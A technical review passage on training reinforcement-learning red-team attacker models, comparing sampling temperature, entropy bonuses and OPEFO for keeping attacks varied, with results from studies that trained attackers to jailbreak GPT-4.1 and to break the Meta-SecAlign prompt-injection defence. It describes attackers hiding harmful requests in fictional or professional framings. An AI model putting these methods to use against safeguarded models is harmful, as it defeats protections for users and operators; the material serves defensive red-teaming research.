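Changing the training loss improved recall more than changing the temperature did. One of the loss functions raised a small model's recall on stories from 8.9% to 12.6% while barely reducing plausibility. For a larger model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9%, but the share of plausible stories fell from 83% to 57%. Training with such a loss requires example texts to cover, which a tester looking for unknown attacks does not have.

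Reinforcement learning may make temperature even less useful. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A higher temperature increased the share of problems that older models solved at least once in several attempts, but it made little difference or reduced that share in recent models with more reinforcement learning. In one of these, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the most likely token typically had over 90% of the probability and the top two together had over 99%.

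An attacker whose outputs GRPO has narrowed may behave in the same way, though the evidence has gaps. Tan and colleagues did not report temperatures above 0.6, where models could fall into endless loops, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking already solved 89% of its problems within 16 attempts, which left little room for improvement. They also found that the network's intermediate layers spread probability more evenly across possible next tokens than the final layer did. Sampling from a combination of layers raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by an average of about one percentage point, so some alternatives remain inside the network even when the final layer gives them little probability.

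### Raising the temperature during training

During training, the attacker learns from the texts it samples (rollouts), so temperature changes which attacks it tries and therefore which ones training reinforces. With the probabilities in the first table, about 1.5 attacks in a batch of 1,536 start with token C at T = 1, and about 42 do at T = 2. If attacks that start with C work well, training at T = 2 has a much better chance of reinforcing them before the attacker stops producing them.

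Higher temperatures also help GRPO by making the samples in each group more varied. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that a low-entropy model sampled at T = 1 produced nearly identical answers within groups of eight. Identical attacks would usually earn identical rewards, from which GRPO learns nothing. Hong and colleagues trained red-teaming attackers at temperatures from 0.7 to 2.0 and found more diversity at the higher settings, though far less than their novelty reward produced.

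### How training can undo the temperature

Suppose that both the sampler and the training update divide the scores by 2. If training then doubles every score, the two changes cancel exactly:

exp(2s_v / 2) = exp(s_v)

Doubling the weights in the network's last layer makes sampling at T = 2 give the same distribution that the original weights gave at T = 1. Every distribution available to the attacker at T = 1 is therefore also available at T = 2. Their ranking by reward is the same, so an attacker that always writes the same successful prompt remains optimal.

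Cancellation can leave an attacker more repetitive than it appeared during training. If the network samples A, B and C with probabilities of 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001 at T = 2, its underlying probabilities are about 0.9996, 0.0004 and 0.000001. A tester who trains at T = 2 and then returns to T = 1 samples from the underlying distribution, which is much narrower.

The higher temperature still makes the attacker search more widely early in training, because scores take many updates to grow. This may be valuable even if the attacker narrows its search later, provided the tester keeps the early attacks.

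A higher temperature also makes the updates smaller. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is (1 − π_T(v)) / T. For the same sampled probabilities, T = 2 halves the change in the score, and dividing by T during sampling halves the effect of that change, so the sampled distribution moves about a quarter as far. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients and largely removes the first halving. But smaller updates may add little variety, because halving the learning rate in Tava's experiment seemed to delay narrowing mainly by delaying success.

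The KL penalty can discourage or encourage cancellation, depending on how the training code computes it. If the code compares the attacker and the reference model at T = 1, larger scores increase the penalty. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, doubling them adds a divergence of 0.116 at each position. At Tava's β of 0.005, this adds a penalty of about 0.06 over 100 such positions, equivalent to six percentage points of success. If the code instead compares the attacker at T = 2 with the reference model at T = 1, the penalty encourages cancellation, because the divergence is zero when the attacker's scores are twice the reference model's.

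### Sampling at one temperature and updating at another

Some training setups sample text at a temperature other than 1 but compute the update as though the policy had produced it at temperature 1. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows that this makes training off-policy, meaning the samples come from a different distribution than the one being trained.

*Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang et al., 2025) describes the usual correction, importance sampling, which multiplies each text's contribution to the update by π(x)/π_T(x). In the three-token example, C appears 27 times as often at T = 2 as at T = 1, so each appearance gets 1/27 of the weight. The average update is then the same as at T = 1, and only its noise differs. The noise can be large because the factors multiply along the prompt. Each A has a weight of 1.15, so a run of 20 As has a weight of about 16. Yang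 and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, but this makes the correction incomplete.

Without any correction, the effect on entropy depends on whether the sampled attacks succeeded. If success has nothing to do with the choice of token, the average push on a token's score is

advantage · ( π_T(v) − π(v) )

The table shows the push on A, the likeliest token.

| Sampling temperature | Successes (advantage +1) | Failures (advantage −1) |
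|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.126 | +0.126 |
| 0.7 | +0.016 | −0.016 |

Lowering the probability of the most likely token spreads the distribution out. Training on successes sampled at a high temperature therefore raises entropy, and training on failures lowers it. At a low temperature, these effects are reversed. GRPO's advantages average to zero within a group, so under this assumption the effects of successes and failures cancel.

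In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in training. When they changed only the sampling temperature of ordinary GRPO, entropy kept falling at both high and low settings. They then added 64 texts sampled at a different temperature to each batch of 4,096. Adding high-temperature successes raised entropy, while adding high-temperature failures made it fall faster than in ordinary GRPO. Adding low-temperature failures also raised entropy, but the reward collapsed.

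The method adds a few successful texts to each update. It samples them at a temperature as high as 1.2 when entropy is below a target, and as low as 0.8 when entropy is above it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 51.6% with ordinary GRPO and 51.7% with the best of three entropy bonuses. A red-team model could use the same method, but early in training it may have too few successful attacks to add.

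### Choosing a temperature for training

Low temperatures during training seem to be a mistake. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a reasoning model at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning stagnated. At 1.0, entropy also fell eventually, but the model learned better early on.

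Yang and colleagues changed the temperature within each text. They reasoned that the first tokens set the direction of a text and later ones fill in details, so the sampler should start hot and cool down. For token t, the temperature is

T_t = max( 1 + T_max − exp(t/d), T_min )

where d controls the speed of cooling and grows during training. With their settings for small models, the temperature after 100 training steps starts at 1.2, drops below 1 after about 96 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 390. This schedule beat fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on the share of mathematics problems solved within 16 attempts. It may suit attackers too, but a 100-token attack would end before the cooling had much effect unless the tester chose a smaller d.

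The best temperature can also change during training. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) warns that the ranking of temperatures may reverse as training progresses, so it samples at several temperatures for every problem. *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) derives an approximate rule for finding the temperature that would change entropy by a chosen factor. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the model to choose its own temperature and reports better reasoning than with fixed or scheduled ones. However, that system learns from the task reward alone. An attacker trained this way would be rewarded only for success, so it might learn to lower the temperature once it had a reliable prompt.

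### What a high temperature costs

Imagine that one token has 99% of the probability and that 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% evenly.

| Temperature | Joint share of the 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 96% |

Each of these tokens gains only a little probability, but there are 50,000 of them. This is an extreme case, since real models usually give most of the remaining probability to a few plausible alternatives. If ten tokens shared the 1%, their joint share at T = 2 would be only 24%. But even a small chance of a bad token at each step adds up over a prompt, as it does under an entropy bonus.

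Models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose at high sampling temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy mainly because they ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, and rarely because they gave more wrong answers. In the most affected model, all the sampled runs that hit the limit at T = 1.3 were incoherent. Two models built on the same base lost 38 and 19 points, so later training matters as well as the base model. A tester should therefore check how temperature affects the particular attacker instead of borrowing a setting from another study.

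### Top-p and min-p

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Control the Temperature* (2025) defines min-p sampling as keeping every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's.

In the extreme case at T = 2, the most likely token has 4.3% of the probability and each of the 50,000 others has about 0.002%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes all the others. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps about 47,000 of them, because it takes that many to reach 95%.

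The order of temperature scaling and truncation also matters. In the nearly settled choice among A, B and C, applying either truncation method after T = 2 keeps A and B, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the sampler truncates first, only A remains, and no temperature can add variety. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, truncates first by default, so a tester who raises the temperature there may see less effect than expected.

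Truncation restores much of the lost quality. In the fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every method improved accuracy at T = 1.3, and the best method for each model and task came within six points of the accuracy at T = 0.7. In the models that had stayed accurate, truncation brought no clear gain at 0.7 or 1.0. Each task had only 50 questions, and La Rosa did not measure variety.

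Claims about diversity are more contested. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reports better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures. According to La Rosa, a 2025 reanalysis gave each method the same amount of tuning and could not distinguish min-p's gains from the others'.

Truncation also places a hard limit on exploration. In the example, C has a probability of zero after truncation, so an attack that needs C will never appear, however many prompts the tester draws. If the sampler truncates during training, successful attacks cannot reinforce C either. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), whose method selects tokens independently of temperature, reports that answers remain readable even at T = 10, where they beat the model's most predictable answer in 52.8% of comparisons. At that temperature the sampler chooses almost evenly among the tokens it has kept,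 so raising the temperature further can add very little variety.

### Temperature compared with the entropy bonus

Temperature changes how each token is sampled, while the entropy bonus changes the policy the attacker learns. Temperature therefore works much faster on an attacker that has already narrowed its range of attacks. Setting T to 2 immediately raises C's probability from 0.001 to 0.027, while an entropy bonus of weight λ raises C's score by only about 0.007λ per update, before multiplying by the step size.

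The entropy bonus is harder for training to undo than the sampling temperature. The reward doesn't penalise an attacker for learning larger scores that cancel the temperature, but larger scores lower the policy's entropy and so reduce the bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that temperature sampling does not systematically encourage structural or deep exploration.

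In the ideal case, the two remedies are closely related. Among equally successful prompts, the ideal policy under a bonus of weight λ and a KL penalty of weight β is proportional to π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ)). This is the reference model's distribution over whole prompts at a temperature of

T = 1 + λ/β

Equal weights thus correspond to T = 2. Papers on reinforcement learning sometimes call λ a temperature, though it divides rewards rather than token scores. The bonus, however, flattens the reference model's distribution, which may still give some probability to attacks that training has made rare. Raising the sampling temperature after training flattens the trained attacker's distribution instead, and those attacks may have almost no probability there.

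Temperature also takes less compute to test, because a tester can compare several settings on one trained attacker, while each new value of λ requires another training run.

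## What tests on red-team models have found

Few researchers have tested these remedies on attacker models. Hong and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2024, with a very small model. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two forms of entropy control on an attacker about a hundred times as large. The entropy bonus made the attacks slightly more varied in both studies, but in the second it also lowered their success rate.

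### The first comparison, on GPT-2

Hong and colleagues ran their ablations on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 137 million parameters. One copy was the attacker, and another, fine-tuned on film reviews, was the target. The attacker received the first four words of a review and added up to ten tokens. The target then continued the text, and the attacker's reward was the probability, as estimated by a hate-speech classifier, that the continuation was toxic.

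The attacker was trained with PPO, a KL weight of 0.001 and a sampling temperature of 0.7. Each method ran with three random seeds and produced about 100,000 attacks. The success and diversity scores cover every attack written during training, so if an attacker explored widely at first and narrowed later, its early attacks still count toward its scores.

The proposed method adds two novelty rewards and an entropy bonus to the usual objective. The novelty rewards encourage the attacker to differ from its earlier attacks in wording (low self-BLEU) and in meaning (low cosine similarity). In this task, the method's attacks were as successful as those from ordinary reinforcement learning and much more varied. The ablations tested whether a simpler change could do the same. The paper presents their results as curves and written descriptions, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

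They first tried KL weights above and below 0.001. As expected from the objective, higher weights made the attacks more varied and less successful. No weight matched the novelty method on both success and diversity.

The researchers then trained ordinary attackers at temperatures up to 2.0. Diversity rose with temperature, but even at 2.0 it stayed well below that of the novelty method, which sampled at 0.7. The comparison is a little uneven because the novelty method also had an entropy bonus.

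A third test examined the parts of the method separately and together. Adding the entropy bonus to ordinary training slightly raised embedding diversity and success but did not change self-BLEU diversity. Hong and colleagues conclude that making the policy more random is not enough. The self-BLEU reward improved both diversity measures. Combining the bonus with both novelty rewards produced the most varied attacks, at a similar success rate.

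### Why a weight of 0.01 worked

Hong and colleagues gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01. Success and diversity were similar at other weights below 1.0, but success fell considerably at 1.0.

Prompt length helps explain this wide safe range. The bonus is −log π(x | z) for the whole prompt, and ten tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 have 108 nats of entropy. Suppose ordinary, varied text of the same length has 30 nats. The table compares an attacker that writes only gibberish, which never succeeds, with one that writes ordinary text and always succeeds. It leaves out the KL penalty, which is small at a weight of 0.001.

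| Prompt length and bonus weight | Gibberish: reward plus bonus | Successful text: reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 tokens, 1.0 | 108 | 31 |
| 300 tokens, 0.01 | 32 | 10 |

In ten-token attacks, successful text earns more reward than gibberish when the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01, but gibberish earns far more when the weight is 1.0. In 300-token attacks, even a weight of 0.01 would favour gibberish unless the KL penalty were much stronger. A tester training an attacker to write long prompts therefore can't simply copy the weight from this experiment. The ten-token limit also kept the attacker from earning a larger bonus by writing longer prompts.

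### Limits of the GPT-2 experiments

Hong and colleagues scored diversity with self-BLEU and cosine similarity, and the novelty method had been rewarded for keeping both low. This gave it an advantage over higher temperatures and the entropy bonus. Its lead may still be real, but another measure might have shown a smaller one.

Counting distinct prompts is a rougher check, because it treats every small rewording as a new prompt. In a later experiment against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the novelty method found about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. The difference is too large to blame on the choice of metric. This experiment did not test a higher temperature or an entropy bonus on its own.

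Two of those four runs produced successful but repetitive attacks, and the other two produced varied attacks that rarely worked. If ordinary training against GPT-2 varies anywhere near as much between runs, three seeds are too few to establish the slight gains from the entropy bonus. The large gap between high temperature and the novelty method is less likely to be due to chance.

The task was also narrow. Ten tokens added to the start of a film review leave little room for different strategies, and toxicity was the only failure that counted. GPT-2 had no safety training to get around. The classifier also made mistakes. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 to check 3,000 replies per method from another experiment, and GPT-4's labels matched 71% of the classifier's toxic labels.

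### An adaptive entropy bonus on a larger attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested entropy control under conditions closer to current practice. Their AdvGRPO framework trains attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the diversity experiments used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to attack GPT-4.1. For each goal, the attacker wrote eight single-prompt attacks of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 1.0. The KL weight was 0.1.

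A language-model judge gave the attackers two graded rewards. One measured how harmful, detailed and relevant the target's reply was. The other, with half the weight, measured whether the prompt was coherent, kept to the goal and followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions. With these rewards, the attackers tended to settle on a few framings.

The bonus came from Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, who used it together with extra weight on rare successes to attack strong defences against prompt injection. Its weight depends on how well the attacker is doing. If r̄ is the average reward in the current batch, the weight is

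λ(r̄) = λ_base + (λ_max − λ_base) · (τ − r̄) / τ when r̄ < τ, and λ_base otherwise

Bullwinkel and colleagues set λ_base to 0.01 and τ to 0.8. With λ_max at 0.1, an average reward of 0.4 gives the entropy bonus a weight of 0.055. The bonus switches off when average token entropy is above 2.0 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about seven tokens. They applied it only to the first five tokens of each attack, on the theory that the opening determines the strategy. Because the bonus is a separate term in the loss, GRPO doesn't rescale it along with the rewards.

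The bonus was difficult to tune. Without it, entropy fell steadily. A maximum weight of 0.1 kept entropy at a moderate level, but a maximum of 0.15 made it rise out of control, and the attacks became incoherent. The earlier experiments on mathematics suggested that an attacker with a KL penalty could tolerate a larger bonus than the 0.005 that ruined one reasoning model. The maximum of 0.1 is much larger, but the comparison is loose because this bonus covered only five tokens and could switch off automatically.

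The explosion is surprising, since the bonus should have stopped once entropy passed 2.0 nats. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the bonus overpowered the rest of the training signal, but they don't explain why the cap failed. The formula may have contributed, because incoherent attacks lower the average reward, and a lower reward increases the weight of the bonus. Whenever entropy fell back below the cap, the bonus would have pushed the attacker towards randomness more strongly than before.

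### How OPEFO balances entropy

The second method, on-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), has no entropy bonus. It comes from *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, which treats the fall in entropy as an imbalance between two kinds of update. For each token in a sampled text, OPEFO estimates how much reinforcing or discouraging it would change entropy at that position:

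ΔH ≈ −η · A · (1 − π)² · ( log π + H )

Here π is the token's probability, A its advantage, H the entropy at that position and η the learning rate. The full estimate averages this expression over the policy's possible tokens. Reinforcing a token lowers entropy when log π + H is positive, as it is for likely tokens, and raises entropy when it is negative, as it is for rare ones.

OPEFO then adds up the estimated increases, U, and the estimated decreases, D, over the batch. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + b and those that lower it by 1 − b, where

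b = (D − U) / (D + U)

If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, b is 0.5. Both totals then become 1.5, so the estimated net change is zero. OPEFO is therefore designed to keep entropy at its current level, and it does not restore entropy that the attacker has already lost.

On mathematics problems, OPEFO did better than both ordinary GRPO and a plain entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its last column covers one set of 30 competition problems.

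| Method | Average accuracy, six benchmarks | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Plain entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Much of OPEFO's advantage over ordinary GRPO comes from making one update per batch, which raises accuracy by 4.6 points without any entropy control. The results for the plain entropy bonus are a warning for red teamers, because it raised average accuracy above ordinary GRPO's but reduced the number of problems solved in 32 attempts. Entropy began to grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps, so the added randomness was not producing a wider range of correct answers.

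### What the two methods did to the attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three attackers for 200 steps each: one with no entropy control, one with the adaptive bonus at a maximum weight of 0.1, and one with OPEFO. They then generated eight attacks for each test goal.

| | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy, in nats | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
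| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus raised token entropy by more than half but embedding diversity by only about 13%, and the attack success rate fell by 10.5 points. OPEFO maintained the success rate but barely changed the diversity scores.

Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the attacker trained with OPEFO and the one trained with no control nearly always presented the request as part of a story. The attacker trained with an entropy bonus also used professional and educational settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these differences as superficial, because every version hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

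That judgement depends on how finely strategies are divided. Tava's seven families would normally count a fictional scenario and a claim of professional authority as different strategies, so the bonus might have scored better under that scheme. The paper prints four shortened examples per attacker for each of three goals and gives no count of strategies. This evidence supports the claim that the range of strategies stayed narrow more strongly than the claim that only the surface changed.

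The modest gain in diversity is also uncertain. Each setting appears to have had only one run, and diversity can change quickly during training. In one of Tava's runs, attack diversity retention rose about 26%, from 0.66 to 0.83, within two updates before falling again. That rise is twice the difference in embedding diversity between the attackers with and without the bonus, although the two studies measure diversity somewhat differently.

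Some of the gain may reflect slower learning. The attacker with the bonus succeeded less often, so after 200 steps it may have been at an earlier stage of learning, before its attacks had narrowed as far. One could check this by comparing it with the uncontrolled attacker at the point in training when that attacker also succeeded 73% of the time. If their attacks were equally varied, stopping training early would work as well as the bonus.

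Failed attacks may also account for some of the increase in diversity. Bullwinkel and colleagues computed embedding diversity over all eight attacks on a goal, including those that failed. The share of failed attacks rose from 16.1% to 26.6% with the bonus, and failed attacks tend to vary more than successful ones.

### Narrow strategies without entropy collapse

The attacker with no entropy control ended with a token entropy of 1.02 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 2.8 tokens at each position. In the earlier experiments, the entropy of mathematics models fell as low as 0.018 nats. So this attacker relied on one main framing, but its wording still varied fairly widely.

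Entropy may not have fallen much in this comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it rose from 0.89 to 1.17 nats in the OPEFO run. If all three attackers started near 0.89 nats, the one trained without entropy control ended slightly above that level. This fits their observation that OPEFO's balancing coefficient b stayed roughly between -0.12 and 0.12, which they take to mean that OPEFO had little to correct. The coefficient alone is weak evidence, because it averaged only about 0.001 in OPEFO's mathematics experiments, where entropy did collapse without the method. But if token entropy was already stable, a method that stabilises it could not be expected to widen the range of strategies.

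They attribute the narrowing to the reward, which favours whatever framing reliably works. Their second reward may have strengthened this effect because it partly depended on following the strategy in the instructions. They suggest training with several sets of instructions but did not try it. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Tava's attackers narrowed too and had no suggested strategy.

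### Evidence from other attackers

Entropy and diversity also come apart in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains an attacker together with other models over several rounds. Its full method combines this repeated training with a penalty for similar attacks. Without either component, the attacker's entropy collapsed, and either one alone was enough to prevent the collapse. The diversity of 1,000 sampled outputs behaved differently:

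| Training | Output diversity score |
|---|---|
| Repeated rounds and diversity penalty | 0.588 |
| Repeated rounds only | 0.514 |
| Diversity penalty only | 0.156 |

The penalty alone thus kept entropy from collapsing but left the outputs very repetitive. This is only indirect evidence about entropy bonuses, because *TriPlay-RL* did not test one. But a tester watching only the entropy curve would have missed most of the difference between 0.156 and 0.514.

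*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) finds less conflict between success and variety. It measures variety by the average cosine similarity of an attacker's successful attacks on each goal. Successful attacks from an untrained Qwen3-8B model were slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, those that succeeded more often also tended to have more varied successes. Greater diversity therefore doesn't always require lower success, and an attacker that fails more often under an entropy bonus may also be losing useful variety.

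The most favourable result for temperature comes from *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains AI agents to protect the interests of the people they represent. An opponent model tried to extract information from a trained agent, and the study counted the items, or slots, it recovered. The opponent recovered between 432 and 477 slots at each of four sampling temperatures. Across all four, it recovered 601 distinct slots, 26% to 39% more than at any single temperature.

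Part of this gain probably comes from making more attempts. Four sets of attacks at the same temperature would also recover more slots than one set, so a fair test would compare four temperatures with four repetitions at one temperature. The sets from the four temperatures also overlapped heavily. Counting repeats, they recovered at least 1,728 slots, so about two thirds of the recoveries or more were repeats. Using several temperatures still has a practical advantage over choosing one, since every setting recovered between 41% and 44% of the slots.

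### Comparing the entropy tests

The two direct tests of an entropy bonus agree only in part.

| | Hong and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | GPT-2, 137 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Maximum attack length | 10 tokens | 512 tokens |
| KL weight | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Where the bonus applied | Whole prompt | First five tokens |
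| Attacks scored | All attacks from training | Attacks from the final model |
| Wording diversity (self-BLEU) | No change | Rose |
| Embedding diversity | Rose slightly | Rose slightly |
| Success | Rose slightly | Fell by 10.5 points |

The two attackers differ in many ways besides size, so the table can't show that larger attackers respond worse to entropy. The bonus could have had opposite effects on success because the attackers had different starting points. The GPT-2 attacker had to discover which few words would make the target's text toxic, and a little randomness may have helped it search. The Qwen attacker already succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts without a bonus, so its success rate had more room to fall than to rise.

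Measurement may partly explain the disagreement about wording. In the GPT-2 task, the complete prompt included the first four words of a film review. If those words entered the self-BLEU calculation, they would have made even a repetitive attacker look varied and left less room for improvement. The bonus on the Qwen attacker acted directly on the opening words, where a change would easily show up in self-BLEU.

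Embedding distance can't show which kind of variety increased. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long attacks. Neither entropy test had such a penalty, although the ten-token limit left the GPT-2 attacker almost no room for padding. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), on another attacker trained with GRPO, argues that the diversity of attacks depends on the whole sequence, not on individual tokens. The results for the Qwen attacker fit that argument, since its token entropy rose far more than its embedding diversity.

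No comparable test has varied training temperature on a large attacker. Bullwinkel et al. and Tava both sampled at 1.0, above the 0.7 used in the GPT-2 experiments, and their attacks still became less varied. Neither study tried a higher setting, so the direct evidence on raising the temperature during training comes from GPT-2.

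## Whether more randomness finds more kinds of attack

The argument for making an attacker more random has five steps:

1. An entropy bonus or a higher temperature raises the attacker's token entropy.
2. An attacker with higher token entropy writes more varied text.
3. More varied text contains more strategies.
4. An attacker with more strategies finds more of the target's weaknesses.
5. A defender that trains on attacks against more of its weaknesses becomes harder to attack.

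If the tester chooses a suitable setting, an entropy bonus or a higher sampling temperature usually raises entropy, and higher entropy usually makes the wording of attacks more varied. Both effects occurred when Bullwinkel and colleagues added an entropy bonus, but the attacks still relied on a few framings. The argument for these remedies therefore seems to fail where it assumes that more varied text will produce more strategies.

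### Why entropy favours strategies with many wordings

An entropy bonus rewards an attacker for spreading its probability over many texts, whether or not those texts use different strategies. Suppose two strategies always succeed against a target, but one can be worded in 1,000 ways and the other in only 10. If we ignore the KL penalty and all the texts that fail, the ideal policy under an entropy bonus gives each of the 1,010 texts the same probability, so the first strategy gets about 99% of the total.

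The table compares this policy with one that uses each strategy half the time.

| | Share of the flexible strategy | Entropy of strategies | Entropy of wording | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split between strategies | 50% | 1.00 bits | 6.64 bits | 7.64 bits |
| Ideal policy under the bonus | 99% | 0.08 bits | 9.90 bits | 9.98 bits |

Moving from the even split to the ideal policy raises total entropy by 2.3 bits and removes almost all the variety of strategy.

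Real strategies may differ much more in how many wordings they have, because that number grows exponentially with the number of free choices. If one strategy leaves a choice of two words at 60 positions and another at 40, the first has about a million times as many wordings. A strategy that depends on an exact format will usually have far fewer wordings than one that works through a story, though a tester may be more interested in finding the first.

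A higher success rate can make up for having fewer wordings. If all the wordings of strategy s succeed equally often, its probability under the ideal policy is

P(s) proportional to N_s · exp( r_s / λ )

where N_s is the number of wordings, r_s is the success rate and λ is the weight of the bonus. With λ at 0.01, the rigid strategy gets an equal share if it succeeds 4.6 percentage points more often than the flexible one. If it succeeds 9.2 points more often, it gets 99%. The policy therefore uses both strategies regularly only when their success rates differ by roughly the right amount.

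With a KL penalty, the result also depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model uses the two strategies equally often and spreads each one evenly over its wordings. Without a bonus, the ideal policy keeps the even split. With a bonus as large as the penalty (λ = β), each text's weight is the square root of its probability under the reference model, so the flexible strategy's share rises from 50% to 91% and the attacker's strategies become less varied. The bonus helps a neglected strategy only if the individual texts that use it are less likely than other texts.

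This calculation concerns the entropy of whole prompts. A token-level bonus or a higher temperature acts on each position separately, so if the first word determines the strategy, both remedies push the attacker to use the possible openings more equally. But the choice of strategy can account for only a small part of a prompt's entropy, while synonyms and incidental details can account for far more. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by applying their bonus only to the first five tokens, but the range of strategies stayed narrow.

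### Why rewording is safer than trying something new

Rewording also reduces the attacker's reward less than trying a new strategy does. Suppose that its usual strategy succeeds 80% of the time in any wording, and that an untried strategy would at first succeed 5% of the time. With a whole-prompt bonus of weight 0.01, choosing randomly between two synonyms at 20 positions adds 0.14 to the reward without making the attack less successful. Trying the new strategy lowers the expected reward by 0.75. The bonus would offset that loss only if the new prompt were 75 nats more surprising than a reworded one.

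GRPO discourages the new strategy further. In a group where 80% of attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure −2. Attempts at the new strategy mostly fail, so their average advantage would be about −1.9. Training would make them rarer even if the strategy would have worked as well as the old one with practice.

### When randomness can lead to new strategies

The best reply to this criticism is that a change of wording sometimes changes the strategy. An attacker that varies its openings and settings may find a method it has never used. If one rewording in 5,000 produces a new method, a batch of 1,536 attacks has a 26% chance of containing at least one, and ten batches have a 95% chance. An attacker that always writes the same prompt has no chance. Even a reward for novelty can reinforce only the attacks that the attacker writes, so every method needs some randomness.

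This is a good argument against letting the attacker become nearly deterministic, but a weaker one for adding randomness to an attacker that already varies its text. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker without entropy control, and it still varied its wording while keeping to one main framing.

A strategy that the attacker finds by chance also has to persist through training. GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, so a new strategy is much more likely to spread if the attacker finds it early, when few other attacks work. Exploration also sacrifices the least reward at this stage, because the attacker's usual attacks almost always fail. Randomness should therefore help most against a target that the attacker can hardly ever beat.

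### PISmith

Yin and colleagues designed PISmith for this situation. Their main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The attacker, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, wrote 15 attacks for each of 100 training examples and went through the examples ten times. Its only reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one.

Ordinary GRPO made almost no progress. Successes were too rare for the attacker to learn a general method, so it copied their particular features, its entropy fell, and it stopped exploring before finding a reliable attack.

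Yin and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty is of little help here. The divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The KL penalty has two parts. The first is the negative of the attacker's entropy, so penalising it encourages variety. The second is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the attacker's prompts. Penalising it pulls the attacker back towards an ordinary language model that hasn't learned to attack the target. PISmith keeps only the first part, which leaves an entropy bonus with no KL penalty.

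Without that penalty, the bonus could easily turn the attacks into gibberish. PISmith therefore applies the bonus only while token entropy is below 0.5. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a later paper on prompt-injection attackers, describes the same cap as a way to stop the attacker from maximising entropy indefinitely.

The weight of the bonus follows the formula that Bullwinkel and colleagues later borrowed, with a maximum of 0.01, a minimum of 0.001 and a reward threshold of 0.5.

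| Average reward | Weight of the bonus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.0055 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.001 |

The weight of the entropy bonus falls to a tenth of its maximum by the time half the attacks succeed. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a plain bonus at that weight had almost no effect on entropy. Yin and colleagues lower the weight deliberately so that the attacker, once it has found attacks that work, concentrates on them. This is reasonable for testing whether anyone can break a defence, but less so for finding all the ways to break it.

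PISmith also multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

γ(r̄) = 1 + 4 · (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5 when r̄ < 0.5, and 1 otherwise

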